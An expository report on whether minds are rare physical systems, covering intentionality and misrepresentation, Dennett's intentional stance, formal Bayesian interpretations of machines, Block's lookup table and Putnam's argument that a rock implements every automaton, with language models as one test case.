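# Are minds a rare kind of physical system? What it takes to predict, plan and believe

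## What the question asks

Philosophers of mind study which physical systems have minds and what gives them minds, and physics, biology and computer science also contribute to the question. A physical system is any part of the world that we can mark off from its surroundings and whose states change by physical law, such as a pond, a planet, a dog or a phone. Every known mind belongs to such a system. The carbon and oxygen in a brain obey the same laws as the silicon and oxygen in a rock, yet a person who sees dark clouds expects rain, while a rock seems to expect nothing. If this difference is real, we should be able to say what the brain has that the rock lacks, and then ask how much of the rest of the world has it too.

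### Aboutness and error

Philosophers call the missing ingredient intentionality, the property of being about something. The person's expectation is about the rain. The word has no special link with intending to do things, and memories and fears have intentionality too. The German philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* breaks his proposal into three theses: mental states are directed at things other than themselves, those things have "intentional inexistence", and all and only mental states have this directedness. Brentano wrote that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it".

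Brentano probably didn't intend that last remark to rule out a physical mind, although read literally it does. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that Brentano's "physical phenomena" were appearances such as colours and sounds, which Brentano took to exist only in the mind, and that "inexistence" meant existing *in* the mental act. Later readers took him to mean that no piece of matter could be about anything, and the problem they found is real. An ordinary relation requires both of the things it relates to exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, there has to be a Caesar. But a person can expect a shower that never comes, and then there is no shower for her brain to be physically related to.

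This is why so much of the discussion is about error. Many mindless things carry information about other things. Smoke means fire, and clouds mean rain, an example from Crane's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* (1998). The philosopher Paul Grice called this natural meaning, and it cannot be false. If a child has spots but not measles, the spots did not mean measles. But a false belief that the child has measles is still about measles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing anything. So a representation, as the term is used here, is an internal state that stands for something else and can be wrong about it.

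The obvious way to build representation out of natural meaning fails because it leaves no room for error. Suppose a brain state means whatever causes it, so a state of Joan's brain means "cat" if cats cause it. Joan then mistakes a small fox for a cat, and the fox causes the same state. By this rule the state means "cat or small fox", so Joan has made no mistake. Any other apparent error would widen the meaning in the same way. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem.

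The same difficulty arises in interpreting artificial neural networks. The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes hypothetical researchers who find internal activity that occurs with pictures of horses and, occasionally, with a cow at night. Correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether the network has mistaken a cow for a horse or has a category that covers both. A reader replies that the mistake lies in the prediction that follows, since an observer who confidently predicts a horse from this activity and then sees a cow was wrong. That seems a sensible test in practice, but it assumes that the prediction is already about a horse, so it shifts the problem to the prediction at least as much as it solves it.

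It would be natural to think of error as a defect that a better animal would not have. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, use an invented pair of frogs to show that this need not be so. Both frogs live among flies and inedible pellets. The cautious frog forms only the belief "fly or pellet" or the belief "neither". It is never wrong, and it eats every pellet it meets. The other frog tries to tell flies from pellets and sometimes mixes them up. It does better than the cautious frog whenever

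c × s₂ × (1 − e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁

where s₁ and s₂ are the chances of meeting a fly or a pellet, b is the benefit of eating a fly, c is the cost of eating a pellet, e₁ is the chance of taking a fly for a pellet and e₂ the chance of taking a pellet for a fly. The left side is the harm the frog avoids by refusing pellets, and the right side is the food it loses by refusing flies. In one of their cases pellets are five times as common as flies, c is 80 and b is 2. There the error-prone frog wins even if it confuses the two 99 per cent of the time. The model takes it for granted that frogs have beliefs, so it is no evidence that they do. What it does show is that false beliefs can be the price of drawing finer distinctions, and that evolution may well pay it.

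### Thought without the question of experience

Whether a system's states are about anything is a separate question from whether there is something it is like to be that system, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. Gertler's *What is “within the mind”?* lists experience and intentionality separately among five features that philosophers have thought peculiar to the mental. The other three are privacy, rationality and agency. Most philosophers would agree that an account of intentionality does not by itself explain experience.

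Separating belief from experience is not entirely neutral. Some philosophers hold that intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things, derives from experience. On that view, a system that felt nothing could not believe anything. Experience matters wherever a view ties the two together, but one can otherwise leave it aside. Even if panpsychism is right that experience pervades matter, it doesn't follow that a rock expects rain.

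### Five capacities

Views of the mind disagree mostly over which capacities count and how demanding a version of each they require, so the terms need fixing.

In the broadest sense, a system predicts if its state carries information about what its surroundings will do next. A stricter sense also requires the state to represent the outcome, which means the representation can be wrong.

Planning is choosing an action by working out and comparing the outcomes of alternatives before acting. A person who pictures the walk home with and without an umbrella, and then takes the umbrella, has planned. Blinking at a raindrop is not planning, because it involves no comparison of alternatives.

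Belief is a state of taking something to be the case. It combines with goals to guide action, and it should change with evidence. It does not require reflection: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) counts the belief that one has a head among ordinary beliefs. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) describe the role that many researchers use to define it, which covers what causes a belief (typically evidence), what actions it leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states, as in reasoning. Desire differs from belief in whether the mental state or the world has to change when the two do not match. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it.

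Belief revision is changing one's beliefs in response to new information. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report a dispute over how closely people follow rational standards when they do this.

A self-model is a system's representation of its own body, states or future behaviour. A simple example is a person's sense of where their hands are in the dark.

### Bayes' rule and mutual information

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far evidence should move a degree of belief, that is, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads

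P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. It is often easier to use in terms of odds. Roche and Sober state that version in a footnote: to compare two hypotheses, take the ratio of their probabilities before the evidence and multiply it by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to the evidence.

Suppose it rains on one day in five, and dark clouds appear on 80 per cent of mornings before rain and 20 per cent of mornings on dry days. The clouds are four times as likely before rain, but dry days are four times as common, so a hundred days include 16 cloudy mornings followed by rain and 16 followed by dry weather. A person who sees the clouds should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of rain from 20 per cent to 50. Someone who becomes certain of rain has overreacted, and someone who stays at 20 per cent has ignored the clouds.

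Mutual information measures how much, in bits, the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about the state of another. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In general the uncertainty H(X) of a variable X is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, with p the probability of each, and the mutual information of X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

the uncertainty about X minus the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known.

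Suppose it rains on half of all nights, and the rock is wet on 90 per cent of mornings after rain and 10 per cent of mornings after a dry night. Before looking at the rock, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it rained. After looking, the observer can be 90 per cent sure either way, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The rock therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the rain.

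That is a respectable amount of information, but the rock doesn't seem to have a belief about the rain. One reason is that mutual information is symmetric, so the rain carries exactly as much information about the rock, and nobody would call the rain a thought about the rock. The other is that if a neighbour's hose wets the rock after a dry night, the correlation weakens a little, but the rock has not made a mistake. Bayes' rule, by contrast, gives a standard that a believer can meet or fall short of.

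### Three senses of "rare"

"Minds are rare" can mean that minds make up a small share of existing matter (rarity by matter). It can mean that they make up a small share of the possible arrangements of matter, so that randomly shuffling atoms would almost never produce one (rarity by arrangement). Or it can mean that they have had few independent origins, however many copies came afterwards (rarity by origin).

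Something can be rare in one sense and common in another. There are about 10⁴³ ways to fill thirty places with letters and spaces, and nearly all of them are gibberish. English sentences are therefore extremely rare by arrangement, but libraries are full of them. Flight is rare by matter, because flying animals make up a tiny fraction of the Earth's mass, but insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it separately. Known life covers the Earth's surface, but all of it descends, as far as biologists can tell, from one common ancestor.

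Rarity by arrangement is the hardest of the three to define. It is a share of the possible arrangements, so it depends on which arrangements we count and how much weight we give each, and there is no single obvious way in physics to do either.

### Seven cases

Definitions of mind are easiest to compare when applied to the same examples. This report uses seven: a rock, a thermostat, a hurricane, a bacterium, a food-caching bird, a person and a language model.

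Almost everyone wants to exclude the rock. The thermostat is more contentious than it looks. The philosopher John Searle once asked John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, what beliefs his thermostat had. According to The Open University's *Minds and mental phenomena*, McCarthy replied that it had three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that its temperature is fine. A hurricane has no designer and did not evolve by natural selection, but it holds its form for days while air streams through it, so it is a good test for any view on which persistence matters.

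Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points partly downward, so when these bacteria follow their magnets they swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Fred Dretske, who did much to develop the information-based account of meaning, thought the magnets could count as representing the direction of safe water. He denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because they do not learn by association and have no integrated set of representational systems to guide them. But he thought that exactly how much an organism needs before it has beliefs is largely a matter of terminology.

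The food-caching bird hides food in many places and comes back for it later. It has no language, which matters because some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, have held that belief requires language. The concept of a mind comes from people, so a view that excluded them would no longer be about minds.

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or parts of words. The program computes these probabilities with an artificial neural network, which is many layers of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights. After "The sky is black, so take an", a model might give "umbrella" a probability of 0.9. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

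The network's weights start out random. Developers then run the network over text, and at each point an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network becomes very good at predicting the next one. Developers usually then train it on example conversations and reinforce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, so that it learns to answer questions and carry out tasks. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the text that the network works on keeps changing and may include results from software tools, such as a search that the model's output started.

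A language model can produce the sentence "it will probably rain" as fluently as a person, but its history and construction are unlike any animal's. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that in most of the older literature, thermostats and chess computers counted as believers only if belief was taken to be a pattern of behavioural dispositions, or only in a parasitic sense. Language models might count as believers on a wider range of theories if they represent things in a complex enough way.

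### Four views of what a mind is

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs when treating it as having them lets an observer predict or explain it well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of treating a system the intentional stance.

Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief, or any other kind of mental state, because of its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever it is made of.

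Teleosemantics is the view that a state represents what selection or training shaped it to track. On some related views, a real mind must also have something at stake, such as its own survival.

According to the free energy principle, we can describe any system that persists apart from its surroundings as inferring the state of those surroundings. On the most generous reading, everything that lasts has something like a mind.

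## Belief as a pattern that makes behaviour predictable

Interpretationism starts from what observers can do by ascribing beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett contrasted it with a kind of realism on which having a belief is like having a virus, a fact inside the person that observers can make educated guesses about. Interpretationists think having a belief is more like having talent or style, which some people have and others don't, though nobody expects to find it inside their heads. Dennett took a position between the two, holding that beliefs are objective but that an observer can pick them out only by using a particular strategy of prediction.

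### The three stances

Dennett explained the strategy with a chess computer, whose next move an observer might predict in three ways. In the physical stance, the observer works from the state of every part and the laws of physics, which nobody could do for billions of transistors. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the computer works as its designers intended and works through the program to find the move. This is much less work, but the prediction fails if the machine has a fault. In the intentional stance, the observer ignores the program and treats the computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. If the opponent has left a queen undefended, the observer predicts that the computer will take it.

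To predict what a system will do, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to pursue those goals. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) quotes this general method at length. One has to attribute beliefs and desires together, because the same behaviour can fit different combinations of them. A man who walks past a bakery may not be hungry, or he may not know that it is open, and one needs to see more of his behaviour to tell which.

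The best argument for the strategy is how well it works on people. Dennett imagined a woman on the phone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, probably with a bottle. A physicist who started from the particles would have to follow the traffic and the queue in the shop to make the same prediction, even though it would hardly ever change if the husband took another road or paid in cash.

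The recipe also works, in a sense, on furniture. Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is always right, but we could have made it without attributing any beliefs to the lectern. The same goes for the rock. The view therefore has to require that the intentional stance predict better than the alternatives, or with less work.

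A thermostat barely qualifies as having beliefs if belief is a pattern that makes behaviour predictable. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought it legitimate to ascribe three beliefs about the room to a thermostat. It has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heater is on or about its own beliefs. McCarthy granted that people can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs to them, but he chose the example because its simplicity makes clear what ascribing a belief involves.

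Dennett also argued that very little ties the thermostat's states to temperature. Somebody could wire the same switch to a float and a valve, and its states would then be about the water level in a tank. As a system gets more senses and more ways to act, it becomes harder to repurpose in this way without rebuilding it. Dennett saw no sharp line between the thermostat and systems that really represent the world.

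The intentional stance can also be tempting where it predicts very little. beim Graben describes an experiment in which the physicists Snezhko and Aranson floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres joined up into "snakes" that swam about, swallowed loose spheres and got faster as they grew. Aranson joked that one had a very bad temper. If we call a snake hungry, we can roughly predict that it will take in more spheres, but this doesn't help much in predicting where it will go next, because the snakes swim erratically. Ordinary physics explains their behaviour completely.

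### Why the pattern is real

Dennett argued that attributing beliefs to people captures something objective about them, even though we may need to do it only because our powers of prediction are limited. He imagined Martians who could compute the closing prices on Wall Street from the motions of particles, without ever needing the intentional stance. They could predict each order to buy shares, but they would not see what all the physically different ways of placing that order have in common.

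*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) puts this in terms of compression. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. One example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. Each picture began as a row of black bars, and a program then flipped some of the dots at random. One can transmit such a picture exactly by describing the bars in a few bits and then listing the corrections. By Shannon's entropy formula, the corrections take about 73 bits if the program flipped 1 per cent of the dots, about 420 bits at 10 per cent and about 730 at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent they take all 900 bits, and no trace of the bars remains. Image files behave similarly. In a test by Tyler Millhouse that Geometry Matters reproduces, a 65-kilobyte picture of a checkerboard compresses to 1 kilobyte, and progressively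 noisier versions compress to 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

Dennett's other example is closer to belief, because it involves prediction. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, where a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Five "on" cells in a certain arrangement form a "glider", which reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict, without applying the rules to any cell, that the glider will be a thousand cells further along after 4,000 steps, unless it runs into something. Dennett thought beliefs are real in the same way as gliders. Predicting behaviour from beliefs ignores most of the detail and sometimes fails, but it saves an enormous amount of work.

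He also accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, for example because one of them tolerates more errors to get a simpler description. Two interpreters could then ascribe different beliefs to one person and both predict her well, and there would be no further fact about which of them was right. How serious this problem is depends on how often it can happen, which some mathematical results now address.

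### Agents versus devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They call a system a device when we describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by what it optimises. They give each hypothesis of either kind a starting probability, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent from its behaviour alone. They tested the method on the paths of an object in a small grid world.

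Suppose, using invented numbers, that the object comes to 20 forks and each time takes the branch that leads towards a certain corner. A device that turned at random would do this with probability 0.5 at each fork. An agent that heads for the corner but slips one time in ten would do it with probability 0.9. The behaviour is therefore (0.9/0.5)²⁰, or about 127,000, times as probable if the object is the agent. If we halve a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, and the agent takes ten more bits than the random device, we divide by 2¹⁰ and get odds of about 124 to 1 in favour of the agent.

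But the object might also be a device that always turns left. If the corner lies to the left at every fork, this hypothesis predicts the behaviour even better, and it is probably shorter. To tell the two hypotheses apart, an experimenter has to move the walls or start the object somewhere else. The device hypothesis then needs an extra clause for every new layout, while "heads for that corner" stays the same length. I think it is most useful to see a goal as a short description that lets an observer predict behaviour in many situations.

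### A Bayesian reading of internal states

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, look inside the system instead. They start with a machine, which is a set of internal states and a rule, possibly involving chance, for how each input changes the state. To interpret the machine, one needs a map and a model. The map assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over some hidden condition of the outside world. The model gives the probabilities of the next hidden condition and the next input, given the present condition. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′,

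P(h′, s | y) = P(s | y) × P(h′ | y′)

for every possible next condition h′. The map and the model together give the two probabilities that depend on y, and the map alone gives the one that depends on y′. In other words, the input has to move the machine to a state that stands for the correct Bayesian posterior.

A simple example is a switch with two states, up and down, that gets a reading of "cold" or "warm" every minute. A cold reading puts it up and a warm reading puts it down, whatever its previous state. The hidden condition is whether the room is cold. We interpret "up" as certainty that it is cold and "down" as certainty that it is warm. In the model, the room stays as it is from one minute to the next with probability 0.8, and the sensor is always right. There are four cases to check, one for each combination of state and reading.

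| State before | Reading | Probability of that reading | Posterior that the room is cold | State after | What that state stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | cold | 0.8 | 1 | up | cold, with probability 1 |
| up | warm | 0.2 | 0 | down | cold, with probability 0 |
| down | cold | 0.2 | 1 | up | cold, with probability 1 |
| down | warm | 0.8 | 0 | down | cold, with probability 0 |

The fourth and last columns agree in every row, so it is consistent to treat the switch as having these beliefs.

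Some interpretations of the switch as having beliefs fail the test. Suppose the sensor in the model is right only 90 per cent of the time, and that "up" stands for a 90 per cent chance that the room is cold and "down" for a 10 per cent chance. If the switch is up, the chance that the room will be cold a minute later is 74 per cent, and a cold reading should raise this to 96 per cent. If the switch is down, the corresponding numbers are 26 and 76 per cent. But a cold reading puts the switch up in both cases, and "up" can stand for only one number. No other pair of numbers works with this model either, because the switch doesn't have enough memory to weigh unreliable evidence.

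A machine with more states can do it. One example from Virgo and colleagues is a counter that tracks how many more readings of one kind than of the other it has received. It has a consistent interpretation as working out which of two coins produces the readings, where each coin favours a different side by three to one. Each extra reading of one kind triples the odds that the coin favouring it is the source, so a count of 0 stands for a 50 per cent chance that it is that coin, 1 for 75 per cent and 2 for 90 per cent.

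These beliefs can be false because the condition concerns only the machine's internal workings. If somebody holds ice against the sensor in a warm room, the switch wrongly moves to the state that stands for a cold room. Natural meaning does not allow for such errors. But this state counts as an error only under the map we have chosen, and nothing in the switch determines that choice.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent cannot see the state of the world directly and has to choose actions using uncertain sensor readings, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over time. A system counts as solving a POMDP if its states can be mapped consistently to beliefs and its output in each state is the best action given the corresponding belief. Suppose the switch turns a heater on when it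 is up and off when it is down, and the reward is 1 for every minute in which the heater is on in a cold room or off in a warm one. If we simplify the model by ignoring the heater's effect on the room, the switch solves this problem, even though the reward exists only in the interpretation and the switch never receives it.

### How many interpretations a system has

The 0.8 in the example could have been any number from 0 to 1. At one extreme, the switch expects the room to change every minute, and at the other it is certain that the room will never change. Both extremes are consistent because one reading always has probability zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't constrain what to believe after an event that had probability zero. So the same switch has infinitely many consistent interpretations, which ascribe quite different expectations to it. Virgo and colleagues point out that studying the internal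 dynamics could not decide between them, although facts about what a designer intended or what evolution selected might.

Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, on which all its states stand for the same belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that a machine with discrete states has no other kind of interpretation if every transition is possible, however improbable. Suppose, for example, that the switch has one chance in a million of ending up in the wrong position after any reading. Both positions are then possible after a cold reading, so both must stand for the same posterior. Real switches occasionally fail, so the exact condition is too strict for real devices as well as too permissive for ideal ones. Virgo and colleagues expect that a similar condition exists for approximate inference.

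In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's behaviour, not its internal states. They define an interpretation as an imagined environment with a signal for success, which fits a system if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success. They prove that every system has an interpretation that fits it, and that a system's behaviour is the only optimal one in some environment if and only if the system is deterministic.

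One half of the proof covers deterministic systems. For any such system, there is an environment in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible, so the system's own behaviour is the only best one. The lectern is an example, since we can describe it as staying put because it believes that everything depends on its staying put. The other half covers systems that act at random. Random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture does as well as possible, so does each behaviour in it. The random behaviour is therefore never the only best one.

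Their framework also shows how closely beliefs depend on goals. Suppose an agent's first step leads nine times in ten to success and room X, and otherwise to failure and room Y, and that the agent cannot tell the rooms apart. In X, a second success requires action A. In Y, a first success requires action B. The agent needs only one success, so its second action matters only in Y, and its best choice is always B. To an observer, the agent looks certain that it is in Y, although the odds are nine to one that it is in X. An observer who was wrong about the agent's goal would also be wrong about its belief.

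Orseau, McGill and Legg assumed that we already have well-defined classes of agents and devices to compare. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) doubt that agents and non-agents can be told apart this way even in principle, because every behaviour is the best one for some goal.

### Is there a best interpretation?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a proposal by MacDermott and colleagues that a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for the goal. The standard example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is missing, every route is equally good, and wandering about looks the same as searching. Every route is also equally good for a mouse near a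 black hole, because it ends up in the hole whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues give a score of zero for any goal that the system cannot affect, which probably rules out treating a stone as if it wanted cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse "affects" the outcome with the black hole depends on how we set up the model.

Their objection about granularity seems to me more serious. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. With a second mouse, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations soon become intractable. Looking inside the system doesn't obviously help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence because,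 as they note, the fault may lie with the classifier. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a system fits a certain modelling framework.

An interpretationist can accept nearly all of this, since Dennett never claimed that goals were independent of any way of describing behaviour. But the interpretationist should add that some interpretations fit much better than others. Suppose we watch a woman make 1,000 choices between two options, which would take 1,000 bits to list. The interpretation "she must do exactly this or fail" has to include the whole list, so it saves nothing. If we instead interpret her as wanting coffee every morning and knowing of three cafés, we might need 200 bits to state the interpretation and another 300 to correct the exceptions, which saves 500. "It stays where it is" is already about as short as a description of the rock can get,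 and adding beliefs would only lengthen it.

This ranking by simplicity and predictive gain rules out the degenerate interpretations. The framework McGregor and colleagues built lacks such a ranking, which they list as a crucial limitation. They suspect the solution involves limits on a system's memory and computation.

The ranking is also limited because the length of a description depends on the language we write it in. Moving to another language adds at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translation manual. For a person, that is tiny compared with what the intentional stance saves over a lifetime, but for a thermostat it could easily exceed the whole saving. So interpreters should largely agree about people but may never agree about thermostats. Experiments can settle some ties between interpretations. For example, offering a mouse a yellow block of wood can show whether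 it goes for cheese because the cheese is yellow. But if no possible experiment would separate two interpretations, the interpretationist has to say that there is no fact about which is correct, and a realist will find that hard to accept.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that behaves like a believer but seems to believe nothing. A team of programmers writes down every conversation of a certain length that a judge could have with a sensible person, and the machine stores them all. When the judge types something, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply that the programmers chose. It only ever finds entries in a list, and Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Yet a judge would predict its behaviour very well by treating it as an intelligent person.

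The usual reply is that no such machine could exist. Suppose the judge types 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. That makes 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, still far more than the number of atoms. And 100 words is less than a minute of speech. Anything that holds a long conversation must therefore produce its replies from something vastly more compact than a list.

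I think this reply successfully defends the intentional stance as a method, but not interpretationism as a theory of what belief is. If an object in the actual world can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, we can be sure that it isn't Block's machine. But Block needed the machine only to be possible. If it is, then being predictable in this way is not the same as having beliefs. Interpretationists could exclude systems of impossible size, but they would then concede Block's point by making belief depend on how a system produces its behaviour.

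The reply fails in narrow domains, where such tables already exist. Programmers have built tables that cover every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, more than 400 trillion positions in all, and a computer can play these endings perfectly by looking up each move. Someone playing against the table does well to assume that it wants to win and knows how. The interpretationist can say that the table has only a very small set of beliefs, like the thermostat, or can agree with Block that the inner workings matter, which leads towards functionalism.

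### The seven cases

On this view the rock has no beliefs, because ascribing them to it predicts nothing new. The hurricane has none either. A forecaster could say that it "wants" warm water, but would predict its behaviour better using the physics of air and heat. The thermostat has a belief or two, but only in a trivial sense.

The magnetic bacterium is only a slightly better candidate for having beliefs than the thermostat. We can predict where it will swim by supposing that it wants to avoid oxygen and believes magnetic north is the way down. We can even predict that it would swim the wrong way and die if someone reversed the magnetic field. But the simpler description "it swims along its magnet" gives the same predictions.

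People are the clearest believers, but the food-caching bird is also a clear one if it goes back to where it hid its food and stops going back once it has seen another bird take the food. We can account for this behaviour in a sentence by taking the intentional stance, but not with any simple rule linking stimulus to movement. The bird's lack of language makes its beliefs harder to state exactly, but no less useful for predicting what it will do.

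The language model also qualifies as a believer, at least to a degree. Someone who assumes that it knows the capital of France and that it is trying to be helpful can predict its answer at once, and nobody could work out that answer from the weights by hand. It is not Block's machine, because even ten trillion weights are far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ entries. How much it believes depends on how accurate such predictions remain when the questions and circumstances change, which experiments on belief attribution in language models can test. On this view, it doesn't matter what the model is made of or whether it feels anything.

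## Mind as causal organisation, and the argument about rocks

Functionalists can say that Block's lookup table has no state that plays the causal role of a belief. On their view, a state is a particular belief because of what causes it and what it does in combination with the person's other beliefs and goals. For example, when a person sees a sign and learns that a bridge is closed, this one change affects which way she drives, what she tells her friends and when she expects to arrive. The table can produce the same words as she does, but each reply is a separate entry, and no entry affects another.

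### Multiple realisation

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for functionalism in the 1960s. As Bishop and Nasuto (2026) recount in *From Maps to Metabolism*, he held that the same program can run on different hardware, and that the same psychological state can occur in quite different organisms. He thought the best explanation of both was that psychological states are states of something like a program. His main example was pain. An octopus's nervous system is very unlike ours, so if octopuses can be in pain, pain can't be one particular kind of activity in a human brain. But an octopus and a person could share a state that damage causes and that makes the animal pull away and avoid the place where it was hurt.

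Searle thought that a simulated mind need not be a mind, just as a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet. But *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a simulated calculator is a real calculator, since one can calculate with silicon, gears or carbon. These examples don't settle whether minds are more like hurricanes or calculators. Still, functionalism is easier to defend for belief than for experience, because we identify beliefs largely by what they do.

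If functionalists are right, minds are exactly as rare as the organisation that produces them, whatever they are made of. We then need to know when a piece of matter has a given organisation, and Putnam came to think that every piece of matter has every organisation.

### Putnam's proof

A finite-state automaton is a list of states with a rule for which state comes next. Alan Turing's example was a wheel with three positions. It clicks round to the next position every second unless a brake is on, and a lamp lights when it stops at one particular position. The brake is the automaton's input and the lamp is its output. Some automata have no input and run from state to state.

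In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A rock and an automaton with two states, A and B, can illustrate it. In this automaton, A leads to B and B leads to A, so if it starts in A, it runs A, B, A.

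The rock's total state specifies the rock in perfect physical detail. Putnam argued that a rock is never in the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks, such as the moving planets, keep changing it. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the sets of total states that the rock passes through in three successive minutes, then no total state belongs to more than one of them.

We can define the physical state a as "in s₁ or s₃", and b as "in s₂". Over the three minutes, the rock goes from a to b and back to a. If a stands for A and b for B, the rock has done what the automaton does. Putnam added that these transitions are causal, since the rock's state in one minute, together with the outside influences on it, determines its state in the next.

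The same argument works for any other rock or automaton. If an automaton runs through a million states, we divide the time into a million intervals and group them in the same way. Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor of the time.

A rock has no inputs and outputs like those that eyes and hands provide, so Putnam made a weaker claim about automata that do. He argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that would produce those outputs from those inputs. If he is right, having the right organisation is just behaving in the right way. Functionalism then becomes behaviourism, and functionalists can no longer say what is wrong with Block's table.

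If the right organisation is enough for a mind, and a rock has every organisation, then rocks have minds. Shagrir points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that each human brain would also have every possible mind at once. Anyone who rejects these conclusions has to deny either that organisation is enough for a mind or that the rock really has the right organisation.

### Chalmers's reply

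Chalmers denied that the rock has it, objecting that Putnam had matched only what actually happened. He did not object that "in s₁ or s₃" is an unnatural state, because he doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

The rule "A leads to B" covers every case in which the automaton is in A, however it got there. If a cloud had covered the sun at the end of the first minute, the rock would have cooled and entered a state outside s₂, so a would not have led to b. Putnam's appeal to outside influences doesn't help, because he had to include the influences during the second minute, and the rock's state should have led to b regardless of them. The automaton may also have rules that a run never uses, such as "C leads to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to C.

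Chalmers then showed that both gaps are easy to fill. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where we set it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states can stand for the automaton's run from A. With the dial at 2, they can stand for the run from C, and so on. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each can only follow one fixed sequence of states from wherever it starts.

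Adding inputs doesn't quite solve the problem. Suppose a box answers 0 to every number we type in and keeps a record of everything typed. A second machine works out at length whether each number is prime, then answers 0 regardless. Each history of inputs leaves a different record in the box, so we can map each record to the state the second machine would have reached after the same inputs. If we also add a dial to the box, it counts as implementing the prime-tester.

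Chalmers thought the problem was that each state in these automata has no internal parts. He proposed using combinatorial-state automata, in which a state is a list of values for several parts, and the next value of each part depends on the whole list (or on a few neighbouring entries). To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must follow the automaton's transition rules for every combination of values they could have.

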